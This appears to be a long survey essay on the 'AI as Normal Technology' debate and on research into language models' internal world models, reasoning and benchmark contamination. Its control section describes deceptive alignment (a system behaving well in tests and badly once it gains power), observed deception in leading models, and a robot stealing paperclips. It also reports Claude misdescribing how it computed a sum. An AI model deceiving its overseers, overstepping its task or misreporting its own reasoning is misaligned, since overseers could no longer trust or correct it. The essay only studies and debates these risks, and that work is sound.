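Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from using it well. They had dismissed the widespread feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in the September 2025 guide they call that dismissal a mistake. Early internet users had years to get used to the idea while prices fell and connections improved, whereas new AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

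Electrification shows that a very useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but it doesn't show that AI will take that long. It also doesn't give a date for AI. Forty years from the invention of the transformer is 2057, and forty years from the release of ChatGPT is 2062, but nobody has shown that either event corresponds to the opening of Edison's power station.

### Capability and power

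Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that people must therefore lose control, because they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the climate. AI adds to its users' power in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

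People would lose control of a capable AI system only if it gained power and then acted against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could stop such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning its goals with human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on preventing it from gaining power.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose to do this mostly with ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program can access only what it needs for its task. An agent that books ferry tickets might have a payment card with a £100 limit and no access to its owner's email. Its designers could make bookings reversible for a day, and add a circuit breaker that stops the agent if it tries to buy 50 tickets. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They expect that people would start approving actions without looking, or that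 less careful competitors would drive companies that required approval out of business.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control AI mainly out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of its rivals, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media turned out differently. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. Some uses of AI will be more like social media, so they want regulation where self-interest isn't enough.

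"AI as Normal Technology" uses similar reasoning against a famous thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. It argues that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly were to steal them from a store, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten anyone else.

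This is a good argument about systems that misbehave openly, but it is much weaker against "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well during testing and badly once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They note that developers can catch it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. These methods may work, but safety then depends on them, because a deceptive system would pass the earlier tests.

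Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to hit or miss, and further measurements removed the uncertainty. More observation is much less likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years. They think misalignment is more like the asteroid, so they favour research over drastic precautions.

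### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this by controlling exports, licensing developers, or banning models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it.

A criminal might use a chatbot to write emails that trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The chatbot can't distinguish this request from an honest marketing job, because only the criminal knows how the emails will be used. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a chatbot wrote the emails.

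Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation can work, since the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training gets cheaper. Governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce it. They also think nonproliferation would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The main dangers would then come from people and companies using AI for their own ends, in ways that increase inequality or undermine democracy, and restrictions would concentrate the technology in even fewer hands. If most applications relied on a few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as shared flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Defenders would lose access to tools for finding security weaknesses, and only researchers at a handful of companies could study the most advanced models closely.

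One reply is that a small chance of catastrophe justifies large sacrifices. In a cost-benefit analysis, an outcome with value *U* and a 10% probability counts as 0.1 × *U*, so if extinction is bad enough, preventing it outweighs almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation because they think nobody can justify the 10%. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past records, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and there are no rules from which to calculate their probability. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

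Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and support for a free press. They admit that others, such as open releases of models, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

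None of this is an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation of risky uses.

### The forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't attach probabilities to their predictions, which describe what they see as the median outcome. They tried to include some predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The table quotes their 2025 essay.

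| Subject | Wording | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The economy and society | "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" | Applies however fast methods improve |
| Risky uses | "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | Only tasks where errors have serious consequences |
| Forecasting | AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" | Particularly teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools" |
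| Persuasion | "the same prediction" for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" | The person persuaded must have something to lose |
| Superhuman performance | "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" where AI can "blow past human performance" | Allows for exceptions like chess, where speed is decisive |
| Jobs | "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will be related to AI control" | As more tasks become open to automation |
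| AI research | "a gradual increase in the role of automation in AI development" | "More likely" than a sudden moment of self-improvement |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous" | Trained for a single objective over a long period, and used in open-ended real situations |

The prediction about forecasting relies on the idea of irreducible error. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22. If *p* is the true chance and *q* is the forecast, the average score is

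*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Skill can reduce only the second term, which in this example is 0.01. If trained teams are already that close to the true probability, even a perfect machine could barely beat them.

But the chance depends on the evidence. If a new poll raises the chance to 90%, the first term falls from 0.21 to 0.09. An AI system that found relevant information people had missed could therefore beat them by more than the calculation suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the guide that better data improves forecasts, but they expect human teams to benefit too.

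Testing this prediction requires deciding which tools the humans may use. The essay specifies "simple" ones, while the guide emphasizes that advances in AI often also make people better forecasters. If the human team may consult the best AI available, the prediction becomes very hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as forecasters' overconfidence or persuaders' impatience.

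The condition about self-interest matters just as much for persuasion. The essay discusses tests by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who in some asked people only whether they believed a claim and in others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity anyway, so such results are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

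### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. When they asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, the pair answered "pretty much like the world in 2025".

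Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". He sees recursive self-improvement as the central issue and was surprised that the essay gave so little space to this loop, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their September 2025 guide that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

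"AI as Normal Technology" is right that some obstacles would slow the spread of AI even if AI could improve itself, but this probably isn't true of all of them. A more intelligent model doesn't change a law that requires a doctor's signature. But if a hospital can't find engineers to connect a model to its records, a model that can do the engineering removes the obstacle. Self-improvement would therefore speed up diffusion most where skilled work is scarce, and least where people have to give permission.

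Alexander also disputed the claim that people are close to the limit in forecasting. He argued that human evolution didn't reward making the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be strange if people had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had meant the limit for trained people with polls, computers and each other's help, not a biological limit. This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that such teams are near the limit, which would take a direct comparison with AI.

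Beyond this, they declined to reply point by point, because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They warned that people who seek a middle position between the essay and *AI 2027* may contradict themselves. But they also wrote that a reader can coherently accept their account of the economy while rejecting their account of safety, since the arguments hardly overlap. The second remark is more helpful, and it allows many middle positions.

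Narayanan and Kapoor said in the guide that they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on where they agreed, and thanked the researcher Nicholas Carlini for organizing it. They cared more about agreement on policy than on beliefs. They also praised Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" for its remarkably accurate predictions about the technology, though he had conceded that its predictions about society were mostly wrong. This record somewhat supports their view that AI's social effects are harder to foresee than its capabilities, but it is also a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously.

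### Whether gradual means normal

Other critics accept that the effects will be slow but object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be recognizable in 2035. She considers this the wrong question and asks instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. On her reading, they go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "normal". She calls this a non sequitur, since impacts may be gradual only at first. She thinks their policy conclusions may still be correct, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more urgent not to slow down one's own defences.

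*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines replaced brainpower too. The post argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be able to do much of what humans do within a few decades.

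Narayanan and Kapoor have some reservations about the word "normal" themselves. They wrote in their guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. By "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable, and they mention AI companions and "AI psychosis" as effects that surprised most observers. They describe their core claim as very weak and, to many readers, almost tautological.

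This answers the complaint about the word, but it leaves the label meaning little. If both an upheaval on the scale of electrification and an outbreak of chatbot-related delusions count as normal, hardly anything could show that AI is abnormal. The specific forecasts and the claim about control are better tests of the thesis. The critics are also right that slow diffusion is no evidence for the claim about control, because a technology can take decades to spread and still be hard to control wherever people use it.

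### The reply to Derek Thompson

In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with the thesis insofar as AI was affecting jobs slowly, but he thought its risks were abnormal because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about. He concluded that governments might need extraordinary powers to stop companies from releasing products.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separated the argument about jobs from the one about misuse and acknowledged that slow diffusion offers no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organization to change. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

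Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that defenders can cope is the history of software security. For years, free programs called fuzzers have found flaws by feeding software unusual inputs, far more than a person could try. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

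They also list cases in which governments sought too much power. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relaxed the rules, and online banking came to depend on encryption. Nuclear nonproliferation has been more successful, at great cost, because bombs require enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI.

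Narayanan and Kapoor kept their thesis and still preferred resilience, but they softened some of their judgements after 2025. In the original essay, they said that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. In the reply, they wrote that AI might upset the balance again and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they saw some value in testing models before release. They had listed export controls as an example of nonproliferation in the essay, but in the reply they called American chip controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree.

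Kapoor and Narayanan maintained that restrictions could delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. A few months may matter a lot to a hospital that needs to repair its software, and they agree that testing before release could give defenders more time, provided they use it. But resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local organizations to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government isn't known for being good at this. They think its poor record is why extraordinary measures appeal to people, and warn that the government will have to resort to such measures if it doesn't invest in resilience.

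## Whether models represent what text is about

Bender and colleagues denied in 2021 that a language model's text has any model of the world behind it, and Marcus blamed chatbots' errors on the lack of such a model. This is the point on which the parrot and autocomplete images could most clearly be wrong, because researchers can test it. A language model might hold only statistics about which words follow which, or it might also hold a usable representation of what the words describe. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), the debate remains central to research on language processing.

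People use "world model" in several senses. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers who study models' internals have settled on a modest one, in which a world model is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. If the data are the written moves of a chess game, the hidden state is the position on the board. A model can have a world model in this sense without being able to simulate the future.

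### Probing and intervention

As a transformer processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The parameters stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations change, so researchers look in the activations for a representation of the situation a particular text describes.

One method is **probing**, in which researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model that processes chess moves represents the position of the white queen. They record the model's activations over thousands of games, label each record with the queen's true square, and train the probe on most of the records. If the probe then correctly predicts the queen's square in new games, the activations must contain information about its position.

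A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. Activations can carry traces of the input that have no effect on the output, and a powerful probe can extract a property that the model never extracts.

An **intervention** tests whether the model uses the representation a probe has found. Researchers leave the text unchanged but alter the activations partway through the calculation, so that the probe would now find the queen on a different square, and then let the model finish. If the predicted moves fit the queen's new square, the representation was affecting the output. If the predictions don't change, the model probably wasn't using what the probe found.

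Language models seem to form some representations that they don't use. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model can build a representation from its prompt and still be unable to use it when making predictions.

### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used a board game to investigate whether a network trained on sequences merely memorizes surface statistics. *Emergent World Representations*, their paper, cites Bender and Koller among those who considered such training inherently limiting.

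In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players moved, not the current colours of the discs.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network started with no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization of whole games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had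 not seen was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when applied to an untrained network, which almost always chose illegal moves. Since a probe can get about three quarters of the squares right even on that network, moderate accuracy is weak evidence that a network represents the board.

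Li and colleagues intervened on the activations to change the probe's output for one square. They then counted the model's errors against the altered board, including both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. The researchers also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so Othello-GPT can't have been recalling a similar game from its training data. Errors on these positions fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

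Linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, had failed on Othello-GPT, with errors of over 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that they failed because the network encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no single set of weights can read off the colour on every turn. Linear probes worked when they were trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and simple vector arithmetic on the activations could change the model's moves.

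*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test on seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict a sequence can be enough to produce a working representation of something that never appears in the sequence. But Othello is a small game with exact rules, and 20 million games cover it far more thoroughly than the web covers the real world. There is also some evidence from ordinary language. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear encodings of places and dates in Llama 2. The most detailed evidence for a commercial chatbot comes from interventions at Anthropic.

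### Inside Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a stand-in for it out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by altering the corresponding activity in the real model.

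Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model responded to a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a shortcut linking "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", but they also found a path through an intermediate step. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so statistics about the words in the prompt can't account for that answer.

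Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". In a test on 25 poems, injecting features for a chosen word at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The model still produced one token at a time, but its earlier words depended on a word it had not yet written. The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

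When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features produced an estimate near 92, while another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text like schoolbooks, separately from learning to add. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reasons. Chiang had inferred from GPT-3's mistakes that it did not carry the 1, and so had not learned arithmetic, but Claude reached the right sum without carrying in the usual way.

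The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model used the feature to predict that year. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Nothing in the citations looked like a sum, so the feature seems to represent something about numbers rather than a familiar string such as "36+59=".

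Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of the model's activity. The examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how often a chatbot relies on them.

### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of a narrower group of representations, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer would alter the chance of the model producing that token, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging the results over 1,000 prompts gave them a direction in the activations for each token.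 They used these directions to list and to change the concepts the model was ready to express.

Researchers asked a language model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence unchanged, but the researchers could read "nine" and then "seven" from successive layers.

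Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on output, so it may be unsurprising that the directions affected output. They partly addressed this by building representations of concepts in another way and splitting each into a part that fitted the word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, when the changes were scaled to equal size.

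A model can also use the same representation for several purposes. According to Anthropic's summary, once the representation of France is active, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost the ability to do more complex reasoning. Both defenders and critics of the parrot description can cite this result, since much of what a chatbot does apparently depends little on these representations but some of it depends on them heavily.

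Gurnee and colleagues compare the system to a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience about how information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. These discussions provided useful scrutiny but were not an independent replication.

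### Taxi routes and a tangled map

Other experiments suggest that a model can perform very well with a poor representation of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each set of directions gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as north or south-west. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

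The model trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations, and nearly all its predicted turns were legal.

Vafa and colleagues argued that legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested more than the next move. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. On this test, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

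They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then drew a second map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes weren't just random.

The weakness mattered when the driver had to leave the planned route. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's moves with other legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%.

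Vafa and colleagues applied similar tests to Othello and seating puzzles. A version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed, but one trained on championship games failed. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it accepted the same further statements after different clues that left the same arrangements possible. These were older models, and a three-seat puzzle is a narrow test, but the result shows inconsistency in a chatbot trained on ordinary language.

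In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and found a good map inside it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the representation of its current intersection with that of one next to the destination. In 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct move from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the representation of a random intersection.

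Beckmann and colleagues attribute the tangled map to the model losing track of its position. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current position is weak, it can represent a wrong intersection instead. This happens mostly late in long rides that are still far from their destination, which were rare in training. The median distance from start to destination was 32 moves in the test, compared with nine in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

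The shortest-route model has no such excuse. The table puts the two models side by side.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Same continuations from the same place (Vafa and colleagues; 1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | 0% | 74% |
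| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting worked in over half the cases (Beckmann and colleagues) | 14.9% | 94.0% |

Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the model with the most impressive directions had a poor map, but too quick to infer from the random-walk model's bad directions that it lacked a map. Random walks reach more out-of-the-way parts of the city, but the random-walk model also had nearly 40 times as much training text and many more parameters, so the variety of routes may not fully explain why its map was better. A third model, as large as the random-walk model but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, also had a poor map.

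Part of the dispute is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a world model as recovered only if the system produces all and only valid sequences, while Beckmann and colleagues ask what the activations contain and whether the system uses it. Someone who relies on the system for directions has reason to prefer the stricter standard, since an accurate internal map is little help if the directions are often wrong.

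### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' orbits had also learned the law of force that explains them. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton later explained the orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applies to falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues trained their model on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

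They argued that a model's assumptions show in how it generalizes from a few examples, so they trained the model a little further on a small set of correct gravitational forces and looked at the forces it predicted elsewhere. The predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula to fit the predictions, they got a nonsensical law, and different samples of solar systems gave different laws. Models tested in a similar way on Othello tended to generalize according to which moves were legal rather than the whole board.

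This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't necessarily bring understanding of the cause. It doesn't show that a transformer can't learn the cause, and *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The model never fully learned their order, so it lacked the accurate representation of distance it needed to work out gravity.

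Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how much of the past it could use. With a long history, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. With a very short one, it developed representations of Newton's forces. The reason is that over a small time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

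2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms come from the data, so the model has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. A model given a long stretch of orbit can predict well by continuing the curve, without computing the force.

An ellipse also represents something real, so a transformer that fits one is doing more than repeating strings of numbers. But training rewards any representation that predicts well enough, and that may not be the one a scientist wants. Liu and colleagues obtained the right one partly by giving the transformer a short history, which they chose because they already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state of motion.

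### Representation without communicative intent

The general claim that systems trained to predict sequences never form a model of the world is false. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model were trained only to predict the next token, and interventions show that they used representations of a board and a city that they had never been shown. The evidence from Claude extends this to a commercial chatbot, but post-training also shaped Claude, so that evidence doesn't show what predicting text can achieve by itself.

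Researchers have to measure how complete such a representation is for each model and subject. Good results on familiar tasks don't show that it is complete, since the shortest-route model performed very well until a street was closed.

Bender and Koller could also reply that representing a board internally does not link a model to a real board. Li and colleagues could find a black disc in the activations because they had true board positions to train their probes on. Othello-GPT itself could not pick up a disc, just as Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut. Yuan and Søgaard weaken this reply a little, since they report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which uses no labelled examples. But a game is almost entirely structure, so their result may not extend to things like coconuts, which also have a weight, a taste and a smell.

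These experiments were even further from measuring communicative intent. Othello-GPT's moves are not addressed to anyone, and the activity that makes Claude answer "Rugby" is not necessarily an intention to tell somebody something. A test for intent would have to check whether a model represents what its listener believes, and whether changing that representation changes what the model says.

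## Whether models solve problems new to them

The taxi model trained on shortest routes gave almost perfect directions until it had to leave its planned route. Chatbots might have the same weakness. A chatbot that solves a mathematics problem may have worked out the solution or recalled it from its training text, but it can't recall a solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

Ordinary test scores don't show whether a model recalled its answers or worked them out, because many tests are contaminated, meaning that the model's training text included some of the questions or answers. If a test has 100 questions and the web has solutions to 50 of them, a model could score 70% by recalling those 50 and getting 20 of the others right, or by recalling nothing and working out 70 answers. Developers can search the training text for exact copies of the questions, but this misses translations and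 rewordings.

Even experts can mistake a model's recall for discovery. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who listed a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers, missed by Bloom, in which other people had solved the problems. This was useful help with a literature search.

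### Altered school problems and growing puzzles

Researchers can get around contamination by changing the questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers turned 100 school word problems from a public set into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Every version of a template needs the same steps, so a model that can apply the method should do equally well on all of them. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, although the strongest models' scores fell very little.

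Adding irrelevant clauses to the problems lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. School problems seldom include numbers that pupils shouldn't use, so these models had probably learned to use every number they were given.

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that a program can generate at any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

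Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens. Even when the researchers supplied the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size. The same thing happened on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that needs fewer moves.

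Critics found two faults in the tests. First, some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under these rules in a boat that holds three people, yet the models were marked as failing them. Second, some puzzles required longer answers than the models could produce. The 15-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, and at five tokens a move, listing them would take more than 160,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which several models used fewer than 5,000 tokens to write a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle.

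The Apple researchers answered that models had failed at River Crossing well before the puzzles became impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the tests and partly supported both sides. The models it tested solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when every puzzle was solvable, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

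The output limit can't explain failures at eight discs, which take only 255 moves. But a small error rate compounds over a long list, as in LeCun's formula, even if the model knows the method. If the models already knew the algorithm and made mistakes while carrying it out, that would also explain why supplying it didn't help. The short program doesn't prove much either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and its solution must appear many times in the training text. The dispute was mostly about whether models can carry out a known procedure for hundreds of steps, and neither side tested whether they can find a new one.

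### Harder tests since 2025

Contamination has affected coding tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, which a model must fix in a way that passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score on this benchmark doesn't show how well a model fixes bugs it has never seen.

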